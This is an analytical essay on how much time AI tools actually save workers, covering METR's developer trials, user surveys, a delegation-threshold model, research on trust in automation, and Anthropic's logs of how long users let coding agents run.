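Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide most of AI's benefit if they are the ones where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 with AI, a saving of about half. If she doesn't submit the tenth task to the study, researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

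METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 was probably part of the problem. Some developers also abandoned tasks when the coin flip required them to work by hand, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one job while working on another and couldn't say how long either had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the published data to see how far selection might have lowered the result. AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a gain of an hour or more, and by 5% on the rest. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best of those observed, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD offers this only as a rough exercise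 and deliberately chose values that favour large speedups. Even so, 20% is not an upper limit, because the job that the METR participant withheld would have shown a saving of 90%, far beyond anything in the sample.

Some developers turned down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI, which shows that they want the tool but not that it made them much faster. The developers in early 2025 also liked working with AI, and many kept using Cursor after a study in which it had slowed them down. A refusal reflects what a person expects or enjoys, which may not match the time saved. METR's belief that developers had sped up by early 2026 has the same weakness because it rests mainly on conversations with them.

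### Quick questions and small chores

Most people who use AI ask it to fix a sentence or look something up, not to maintain a million lines of code. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested tasks like these in three studies with 2,691 American adults. The 24 tasks included finding a spelling mistake, naming an Olympic medallist and adding 27 and 56, all of which people could do by hand in under five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat window beside the task.

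In the largest of the three studies, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, by hand or with the chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People predicted their own unaided speed well but thought that AI would be twice as fast as it was. General optimism about help doesn't explain this error, because they expected help from another person, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, to save them only about 11 seconds. AI slowed people down by an average of 10 seconds on the easier half of the tasks.

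A better model than GPT-4o, which was old by 2026, would have changed little, because people spent 48.7 of the 86.2 seconds on the prompt, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions. Even if the answers had appeared instantly and taken no time to read, the model would have saved at most 45 seconds, less than people expected. For such tasks the user's typing is the bottleneck, and only a tool that needs no prompt can remove it.

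Experience didn't correct the mistake. In another of the studies, some participants had to do two tasks with AI and others by hand, and then everyone did two easy tasks however they liked. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster. This could just be inertia, since Yu and colleagues measured it within a single session. Still, it is the opposite of the hot stove effect, in which a few bad results drive people away from a tool for good. Wasted half-minutes are harder to notice than wrong answers, so a reliable but slow tool can keep its reputation indefinitely.

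The people who made predictions and the people who did the tasks were mostly different, so the experiment shows an error in the average prediction but doesn't measure any individual's error. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who had little reason to care about the results. Before comparing times, the researchers also discarded wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7% of those written by hand and 2.3% of those written with AI. The chatbot may therefore have halved the rate of bad answers, a benefit that the time comparison doesn't include.

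### Speed uplift and value uplift

Time is also a poor measure because AI changes which jobs people bother to do. Speed uplift is how many times longer the work done with AI would have taken without it. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it. When asked about productivity, people often report speed uplift, which can be very different from value uplift.

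Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and, without AI, produces work worth 100 units, or 2.5 units an hour. With AI, she spends 5 hours making interactive dashboards that would have taken her 50 hours by hand but are worth only 5 units to the company. She spends the other 35 hours on her ordinary work, which she does 1.3 times as fast with AI.

| | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take by hand | Value |
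|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboards | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Ordinary work | 35 | 45.5 | 113.75 |
| Whole week | 40 | 95.5 | 118.75 |

Her speed uplift is 95.5 / 40, or about 2.4. Her value uplift is 118.75 / 100, or about 1.2. She can truthfully say that AI has made her more than twice as fast, even though her employer gets only about a fifth more value from her work.

If she had spent all 40 hours on ordinary work, both uplifts would have been 1.3. Making dashboards raised her speed uplift to 2.4 but lowered the value of her week. The two measures would agree only if dashboards that take an hour to make by hand were worth as much as an hour of her ordinary work, in which case she would probably have been making some before AI. Value uplift can also exceed speed uplift if AI makes possible a job worth far more than the usual ones.

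Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. Respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders, and managers. The median speed uplift they reported was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

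METR says these answers deserve less trust than a trial. Two of the value questions were meant to mirror each other, but people's answers to them differed considerably. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may consist largely of people with strong feelings about AI. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and even there METR thought the gain was in quantity, not value.

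METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They are especially aware that developers misjudged AI in 2025, and METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the result suggests that people's answers depend partly on what they have read about other people's answers.

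Respondents also recalled a value uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, compared with 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. They gave all three figures in one sitting, so the rise is not a measured trend. Someone who believes that AI is improving quickly will naturally choose numbers that rise. METR hopes to question the same people again to see whether they remember their earlier answers as lower than they were.

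The speed question is also ambiguous. A person can take it to mean the work they would have done without AI, in which case the analyst's answer is 1.3, or the work they actually did with AI, in which case it is 2.4. METR suspects that people surveyed at Anthropic, whose answers the company uses in its safety assessments, have the second meaning in mind.

### When reported savings fall

The same ambiguity makes it hard to interpret one of the more surprising survey results of 2026. In Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* (2025), which covered 3,500 developers and managers, 99% of developers said that AI saved them time, and 68% said that it saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the software company repeated the survey with about 1,100 developers and 400 managers. The share of developers who saved at least ten hours had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's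 *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). (Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives 25%.)

Models improved a lot between the two surveys, and 87% of the developers in 2026 agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster. Yet people saved less time, probably in part because work increased in other parts of the job. According to Inside IT, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, and about half said that searching for information and sitting in meetings slowed them down. InfoQ reports that only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI, and that managers spent more time correcting AI output than developers did.

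Another part may be that the question can be read in more than one way. The analyst in the example could honestly give three answers. AI saves her 55.5 hours a week if she subtracts the 40 hours she worked from the time all her work would have taken by hand, 10.5 hours if she counts only her ordinary work, and none if she goes by what time she goes home, which hasn't changed. In 2025, when AI was new to many developers, they may have counted the hours a task would once have taken. By 2026 they had probably filled the saved hours with other work and got used to the faster pace, so they no longer felt they were saving time.

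The 2025 figure may also have been too high. METR's developers were losing time that spring while believing they had saved a fifth of it. If Atlassian's respondents made the same mistake and have since become more realistic, their reported savings could have fallen while their real savings rose. The two samples also differ, and Atlassian didn't time anyone, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A fall in reported savings is therefore not evidence that AI has stalled.

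In the wider research, self-reports are also more favourable than measurements, but the gap is smaller than METR's trial might suggest. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. The papers used 187 different indicators of productivity or something close to it, from lines of code to job satisfaction, with five or six in a typical paper. For the papers that dealt with productivity directly, the reviewers sorted each result by direction.

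| Type of result | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 71% | 22% | 7% | 90 |
| What researchers measured objectively | 55% | 31% | 14% | 77 |

Most results of each kind were positive, so METR's trial, in which the perceived and measured effects went in opposite directions, was unusual. The 16-point difference is only a rough guide, because counting results by direction treats a 2% gain and a 50% gain alike, and one paper can contribute several results.

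Some of the difference comes from how researchers phrase their questions. If a survey asks people whether they agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool", those who disagree may mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down, and their answers don't show which. Wittig and colleagues also found that developers who reported gains were often critical of the tools' accuracy. So users can notice a tool's mistakes without lowering their estimate of how much time it saves. Similarly, the developers in METR's study rejected most of the AI's suggestions and still believed that it was helping.

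### Which results still apply

The 19% slowdown is out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the tasks in the trial took the developers two hours on average. By METR's formula with k set to 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on a two-hour task about 32% of the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 93% of the time, or about 80% if its curve is as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models would do worse on the trial's tasks, because a task that takes two hours for a maintainer who knows the code would take anyone else much longer. Still, unreliable output was one of the five likely causes of the slowdown, and output is now much more reliable. Developers can also now run several agents at once, which Denicola considered the most promising way to gain time and which the early-2025 trial wasn't designed to measure.

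Other causes will have faded less, because better models don't automatically have information that a maintainer never wrote down, and somebody still has to review the code. The saving on a mature project may therefore be much smaller than on a new one. The late-2025 results were unreliable from the start and are now out of date, so there is no good experimental figure for how much time current tools save experienced developers.

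People will probably keep misjudging the time AI saves them as models change, because the error depends on people and not on a particular model. But the size of the error may have changed. The 39-point gap came from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from every claim made today. When AI turns a 20-hour job into a two-hour one, a developer who has done such jobs before will almost certainly notice.

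One person's work is too little to detect a modest time saving. METR needed 246 tasks to get an interval of 2% to 39%. With Denicola's 19 tasks and the same scatter, the interval would be about 3.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. If AI made no difference, that interval would run from roughly 43% less time to 75% more. A developer who reports being 20% faster therefore could not have tested that from their own experience, even with perfect records.

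A company can pool records from many people, and it can easily copy METR's design, in which people list their tasks and expected times, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task, and log their hours. It will run into the same refusals, however. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops people from holding any back but is less realistic than letting them choose their own work. METR could also assign each person to work either with AI or without it. This would prevent people from picking tasks to suit the coin flip, but it would need more participants, and those assigned to work without AI would have to do so for every task.

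## When a person hands a task to AI

The developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour had decided, presumably without timing themselves, that working without AI wasn't worth the money. People make a smaller version of this decision whenever they choose between doing a task themselves and handing it to an agent. A slightly better model can reverse that choice, and a simple calculation shows when.

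### The delegation threshold

Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand. To delegate it, she needs s minutes to specify what she wants and c minutes to check the result. The model succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she has to do the task after all and loses another r minutes, for example in undoing the damage. On average, delegating costs her

s + c + (1 − p)(T + r)

and it pays when this is less than T. Solving for p gives

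p > (s + c + r) / (T + r)

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold, the success rate above which handing a task over costs a person less than doing it.

For example, a programmer might have an hour-long task that takes 5 minutes to specify and 10 to check, and a failure would add an extra 15 minutes. Her threshold is 30/75, or 40%. An accountant's task takes just as long to do, specify and check, but after a failure she needs an hour to restore a client's records, so her threshold is 75/120, or 62.5%. The table shows the average time each would save per task by delegating to each of four successive models.

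| Release | Chance of success | Programmer saves | Accountant saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4 min | −33 min |
| 2 | 45% | 4 min | −21 min |
| 3 | 55% | 11 min | −9 min |
| 4 | 65% | 19 min | 3 min |

The programmer starts delegating with the second release and the accountant with the fourth. Each goes from handing over none of these tasks to handing over all of them, and each may well say that AI began to work with that release. By METR's formula with k = 1, these success rates on a one-hour task correspond to time horizons of 32, 49, 73 and 111 minutes, so the horizon grows by about half with each release, with no jump at the second or fourth.

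The switch is abrupt in more general models too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lets a worker also choose how much effort to put into checking. Her benefit is linear in the share of work she delegates, so she always does best by delegating all of it or none. A tiny change in her ability or the AI's can move her between working by hand, delegating with checks, and delegating without them. When the paper adds a cost that rises ever faster with the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is smoother. Many real jobs probably fit this second case, because people can often hand over one piece of a task and keep the rest.

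The formula explains a jump in behaviour better than a jump in benefit. At the second release the programmer saves less than four minutes in an hour, which nobody could notice without records. In *November Inflection* (2026), published on the software consultant Martin Fowler's website, a programmer of almost four decades recalls writing their last lines of code by hand in late 2025 without realising it at the time. We would expect this of someone who switched close to the threshold. A person who feels a leap has either noticed the change from typing to reading or switched well after AI began to save time.

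### What a failure costs

The cost of failure is the hardest term in the formula to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. Ethan Mollick does a similar calculation in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, using figures from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals about seven hours, checking took one hour, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human 72% of the time. Mollick puts the average saving at three hours. The formula gives the same saving, and a threshold of 29%, if specifying the task takes another hour and the only cost of a failure is the time to redo the job.

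*Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates how much faster professionals work when they delegate to GPT-5, whose work judges preferred to the professional's 39% of the time. A task took the professional 404 minutes, and reviewing a draft took 109. If people redo every failed draft from scratch, delegation makes them only 1.12 times as fast. If fixing failed drafts took no time, they would be 3.56 times as fast, and a better model could not raise that figure above about 3.7 unless reviewing also got faster. Both estimates assume that the reviewer catches every mistake.

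When a person can keep part of a failed draft, r is negative. If each failed draft still saved the programmer half an hour of work, a failed attempt would take her 45 minutes in all, and delegating would save her time even if the model never fully succeeded. This may be why people happily use AI for first drafts long before they would trust it with finished work.

Retrying also changes how much time a person saves. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, retrying until one succeeded would make GDPval's professionals 1.39 times as fast. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks, and a person who kept retrying one of those would only lose more time.

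### Many people, many thresholds

Thresholds differ because people need different amounts of time for the same work. A programmer who knows the code well enough to do a task in 30 minutes instead of 60 has a threshold of 67%, if everything else is the same. Experts therefore have good reason to wait longer than beginners before handing tasks to AI, and the maintainers in METR's first trial were experts.

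Suppose the thresholds of a large group follow a bell curve with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and each new model raises the chance of success by ten points.

| Chance of success | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who delegate | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Use grows by 15 points, then by 30, 30 and 15, forming an S-curve. Adoption seems to take off in the middle and stall towards the end, although the models improve by the same amount every time. People who already delegate save more with each release, even after the number of users has stopped rising.

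The same arithmetic applies to one person who does many kinds of task. Her thresholds for delegating them will differ, so the total she delegates should rise gradually. A sudden change in how much she delegates across all her tasks needs a further cause that affects many of them at once, such as a change in what she believes about the model.

### Trust and self-confidence

The formula uses the model's true chance of success, but people act on their own estimate of it. Engineers and psychologists studied the same problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). Here, misuse means delegating a task when the true success rate is below the threshold, and disuse means refusing to delegate when it is above.

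*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because a person may trust a tool but lack the time to set it up.

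Whether people rely on a machine also depends on how good they think they are at the task. For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. A statistical model based on the operators' trust, self-confidence and individual leanings accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published the work in 1994, reporting that operators who were confident in themselves and had little trust in the controllers tended to work by hand, while those with little self-confidence tended to leave the controllers on.

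In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. For each item, people either answered themselves or let a simulated AI assistant answer, and then saw whether the assistant had been right. The researchers had fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. People delegated more when they believed the assistant was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. Their belief about the assistant's accuracy had a somewhat stronger effect.

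In the formula, self-confidence is roughly a person's estimate of T. Someone who thinks an hour-long job will take her 30 minutes will wrongly refuse to delegate it when the AI's success rate is between 40% and 67%.

### Why trust lags behind performance

After each answer, people in this experiment moved their estimate of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, would have required. They also carried their impressions from one kind of task to the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. An estimate ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting estimate about three points higher on the next.

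Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reports did not change at all after feedback, while those that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule required. If people's beliefs change in the same way as their reports, a person can see several surprising results before changing her mind all at once, which would make her switch to delegating even more sudden. But participants may have left the slider alone when their opinion had shifted only a little, and it is not possible to tell from the data which happened.

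Trust also changed with a delay in the pasteurisation experiments, falling over several trials after a fault instead of all at once, and taking time to return after the repair. Some of this delay comes from a loop that Lee and See describe, in which people stop using automation they distrust and so learn no more about it, as in the hot stove effect. The loop is strongest for machines that carry out actions, because nobody can watch them work without relying on them. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover when reliability improved. Coding agents carry out actions, so a programmer who never starts one learns nothing about how well it works, though she can see the quality of autocomplete suggestions even on days when she rejects them all.

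People's early experience with a machine affects their trust in it more than it should. Lee and See report that people trusted and used automation less when it began badly and improved than when it began well and got worse. Small, unpredictable faults also damaged trust more than large, constant ones, because operators can learn to work around a constant error. Both findings may apply to language models, which began badly at most professional work and make errors that are hard to predict.

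*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reproduces a comment in which Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, described his own slowness to hand a task to the model. He was hunting a memory leak with his usual tools when a colleague asked Claude, which found and fixed the leak on the first attempt. Cherny thought that new graduates often used the models best because they lacked "legacy memories formed when using old models". He has an interest in promoting the product, but the story is unflattering to him.

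If the programmer's estimate lags behind the truth, the small benefit at the threshold becomes a large one. Suppose her estimate is correct at the first release and then closes half the gap to the truth with each new model. It reaches exactly 40% after the second release, which is not enough to persuade her, and 47.5% after the third. She therefore starts one release late, and her first saving is 11 minutes a task instead of 4. If she tries nothing new until the fourth release, she goes straight from no saving to 19 minutes. She is right that her own work sped up suddenly, but the models improved over several months.

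People are also slow to lose trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Lee and See describe how people who trust a machine watch it less, so they miss occasional faults and their trust keeps growing. In one flight simulation they cite, giving the monitoring job back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. Someone who has stopped checking an agent's work may therefore delegate more each month even if the agent has not become more reliable.

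### The jump of December 2025

The threshold can explain why users of the same model reached opposite conclusions that winter. One programmer found basically no change since August when he tried to build a note-taking app with Claude Opus 4.5. He tried writing detailed specifications with the model's help and also giving it free rein, but either way he had to explain a great deal and report the bugs by hand. Another programmer, who worked on an existing codebase of a million lines, now made 80% to 90% of his changes with agents and said that this was worthwhile for the first time. Much of his work was refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), which is quick to describe, and existing tests and automatic type checks catch many mistakes.

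Both reports can be right if the first man needed much more time and effort to specify the task and check the result, and his model was much less likely to succeed. But the threshold can explain almost any pair of reports, because any refusal to hand over a task fits if specifying and checking take enough effort. To test it, someone would have to record that time and effort before the new model came out.

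Varied thresholds explain the timing less well. If people's thresholds differ, they should switch at different releases, but surprisingly many programmers reported a jump within the same few weeks. Those weeks also didn't match the release. Nathan Lambert noted in *Claude Code Hits Different*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 but that the improvement seemed to arrive at least weeks later. Something besides the new model must have led people to switch at about the same time.

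Lambert suspected that the gains came from the software around the model. He wouldn't have been surprised if a small change to Claude Code had produced massive gains, "real (or perceived)". Better software could raise the chance of success or cut the time a person spends specifying and checking, and either would lead many users to start handing tasks to AI at once. The bugs that Anthropic found in Claude Code the following April show that software alone can change the quality of results. But Lambert did not identify any change, and the gains would have looked the same to him if he had just been slow to notice them.

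Free time is a simpler explanation. In LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), Simon Willison attributes part of the excitement to the many people who spent the Christmas holidays playing with the new models. A holiday breaks the loop of disuse because people retry things they had given up on, and failure matters less. It also explains the delay and why everyone noticed at the same time. But free time can't give the models new abilities, so it explains when people discovered the gains, not how large the gains were.

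Imitation probably added to this. Enthusiastic posts by well-known programmers raised other people's expectations, and the set-ups they shared made it easier to start. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models better and that the tools around the models had improved. Andrej Karpathy wrote in late December that he could be ten times more powerful if he combined what had become available over roughly the past year, which suggests that he too was catching up. Imitation also makes public reports less reliable. The programmer with the note-taking app said he believed in a great leap whenever he relied on what others wrote, and stopped believing when he went back to coding. He guessed that people who failed kept quiet because they blamed their own skill. If he is right, the reports of that winter exaggerate how general the jump was.

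The models may really have improved faster. Willison thought something fundamental had changed, and he credited reinforcement learning on code. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up from October 2025 fits this, but it is an average over a year. That December, a reader of *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* ran a standard test for trend breaks on METR's data. It showed a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five, and none afterwards. Few models had come out since then, so the test could easily have missed a recent break.

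An ordinary improvement between models may have been enough to move many people at once, without a sudden acceleration. On METR's January estimates and with k at 1, GPT-5 would complete a two-hour task 64% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 73%. If people's thresholds were spread as widely as in the earlier example and centred on that range, that one model would pass the thresholds of 28% of them. They would then have discovered this in the same fortnight, while experimenting over the holidays. This seems the most likely explanation for most of the jump. Better software and a somewhat faster trend probably contributed too, by amounts that nobody has measured. Researchers could measure them by running the August and December models in both the August and December versions of Claude Code, on tasks that people had given up on in August, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

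### What changes delegation when the model does not

The threshold depends on the effort of specifying the task, the effort of checking the result and the consequences of failure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task that affect whether to delegate it, including its cost, how uncertain the outcome is, how hard the result is to check and whether the effects can be undone. In the next table, one condition changes at a time for the programmer, while the model's chance of success stays at 45%.

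| Change | Her threshold | Does she delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Yes |
| Automatic tests cut checking from 10 minutes to 2 | 29% | Yes |
| Each attempt costs $10, and her time is worth $60 an hour | 53% | No |
| The agent must ask permission at each step, which takes 15 more minutes of her attention | 60% | No |
| She becomes liable for failures, which now cost her an hour | 62.5% | No |
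| Her employer rewards AI use, and the credit is worth 15 minutes to her | 20% | Yes |

The price of AI has begun to affect how much work people delegate to it. Willison has noted stories of companies surprised by how much their staff's use of language models was costing, and staff will delegate less if a company responds by limiting spending. A lack of permission can stop delegation altogether. In an interview with UNLEASH (2026), Mollick described some organisations as stuck "trying to get approval from Legal", and their staff's failure to delegate is not evidence of what they think of the models.

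Liability matters because r is the cost to the person who decides, who may not bear most of the damage. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who is poor at checking and not especially fast will still delegate everything without checking, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra failures, but her employer ends up worse off. If the AI improves to 70%, still below the workers' own rate, faster workers who are poor at checking also delegate everything. Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took 117 seconds a case instead of 173 and got 15 cases fully right instead of 17. A difference of two cases is too small to prove that accuracy fell, but saving a third of the time would tempt most people.

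Employers can also push in the other direction. LeadDev quotes James Stanier, chief technology officer of the health software company Nordhealth, advising new engineering managers that "Use of AI is now required." Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for managers imposing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. Requiring AI use is not necessarily abuse, and it can help when staff have given up on a tool too early, because it forces them to try again. But it does harm on tasks where the model's success rate is still below the threshold, because people will delegate those tasks to follow the rule and lose time by doing so.

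## What records of delegated work show

Agent software logs how much work users hand over. Since late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from these logs, covering both customers and their own staff. The figures don't depend on anyone's memory or sense of speed, but they reflect users' choices as well as the model's ability. For example, the logs will contain mostly successes if a programmer gives the agent only easy tasks, and only short runs if the programmer interrupts it every minute, whatever the model could have done alone.

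### How long users let an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

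This rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasoned that the figure would have jumped with each new model if the models' ability alone determined how long users let them run. It suggested that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious projects, while the software around the model improved. It concluded that there was a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

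The smooth rise is weak evidence that something other than the models' ability lengthened the turns. Users have different thresholds for delegating and take different amounts of time to try a new model, so a sudden improvement in the model could still change use gradually. The turns also lengthened at a rate close to the measured trend in ability. They grew from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months, which is a doubling about every four months, while METR's time horizons were doubling about every three. The match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest a cause other than ability.

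After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, although the models had not got worse. Anthropic noted that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people back from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. New beginners alone can lower the figure. If the number of turns doubles and none of the new ones are long, a turn that was the longest in 500 becomes the longest in 1,000. The new users' turns may also have kept the median from showing longer turns among experienced users.

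Anthropic also compared its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time. The 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn then lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours are the time a person would need, and Anthropic's 42 minutes are the time the agent ran. If an agent takes 20 minutes to rewrite a reporting script that would take a programmer five hours, Claude Code logs a 20-minute turn and METR would count a five-hour task. If the agent spends 40 minutes waiting for slow tests to confirm a ten-minute fix, the smaller job produces the longer turn. The sevenfold difference therefore doesn't measure the size of the overhang.

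METR's agents work alone, while Claude Code often stops to ask the user questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Turn length therefore depends partly on how Anthropic trained the model to behave when it is unsure.

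Anthropic also had evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models would produce both changes even if there were no overhang.

Supervision also changed with experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step can stop a mistake before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Using automatic approval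 therefore doesn't reliably show that a person has stopped supervising.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may be a selection effect. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so users who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would mostly have left before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic could check this by following the same users from their first session to their 750th.

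An overhang probably exists, because people's trust lags behind a machine's performance. But the word can make sensible caution sound like a mistake. A model with a five-hour time horizon fails half of all five-hour tasks, so an accountant who delegates only when the chance of success is at least 62.5% is right to keep those tasks. People also seem to consider the consequences of failure when they delegate. Of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. To measure the overhang, a company would have to rerun closely supervised tasks without supervision and count how many the agent completed well enough to be worth handing over.

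### How much of their work staff hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

Some people took "fully delegate" to mean work that needed no checking, and others took it to mean work that needed only a light check. The answers were also coarse. The *Claude at Work Survey*, the form Anthropic used, offers five bands for the matching question about the following year, and the lowest is 0–20%. Someone who could delegate nothing would tick the same box as someone who could delegate a full day's work each week, and a rise from 2% to 18% would not show.

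In the interviews, staff said they delegated work that was easy to check, low in stakes or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that needed knowledge of the organisation. One person rarely used Claude for a task that would take less than ten minutes, and another found it quicker to do a job than to explain everything Claude would need to know about the team's code. Except for boredom, these reasons correspond closely to the terms in the delegation threshold. One engineer compared the growth of trust to using Google Maps, at first only on unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute.

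Although the survey showed that staff delegated little, Anthropic's logs showed that delegation was growing fast. Over six months, the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20, and the share of its use that went to building new features rose from 14% to 37%.

A later survey asked roughly 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could already handle. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives figures that don't support its title. About 33% of users said 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said all of them. About half therefore said at least 30%, but 18% said 60% or more. The survey also asked what users thought AI could handle, which is a looser standard than what they could hand over completely, so the difference from the staff survey doesn't measure a year's progress.

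Anthropic has since tried to measure its whole research operation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

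In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and notes that the index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. No kind of work was fully autonomous.

The index improves on a log of agent sessions by also counting work that nobody delegates. But a category adds nothing to the 26% until Claude's role in it reaches the "leading" level, and then it adds its full weight. If many categories were just below that level in the spring, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it within a few months. The index can therefore jump for the same reason that an individual's use of agents can. Claude also rates its own company's use of Claude, and outsiders can't yet check the ratings.

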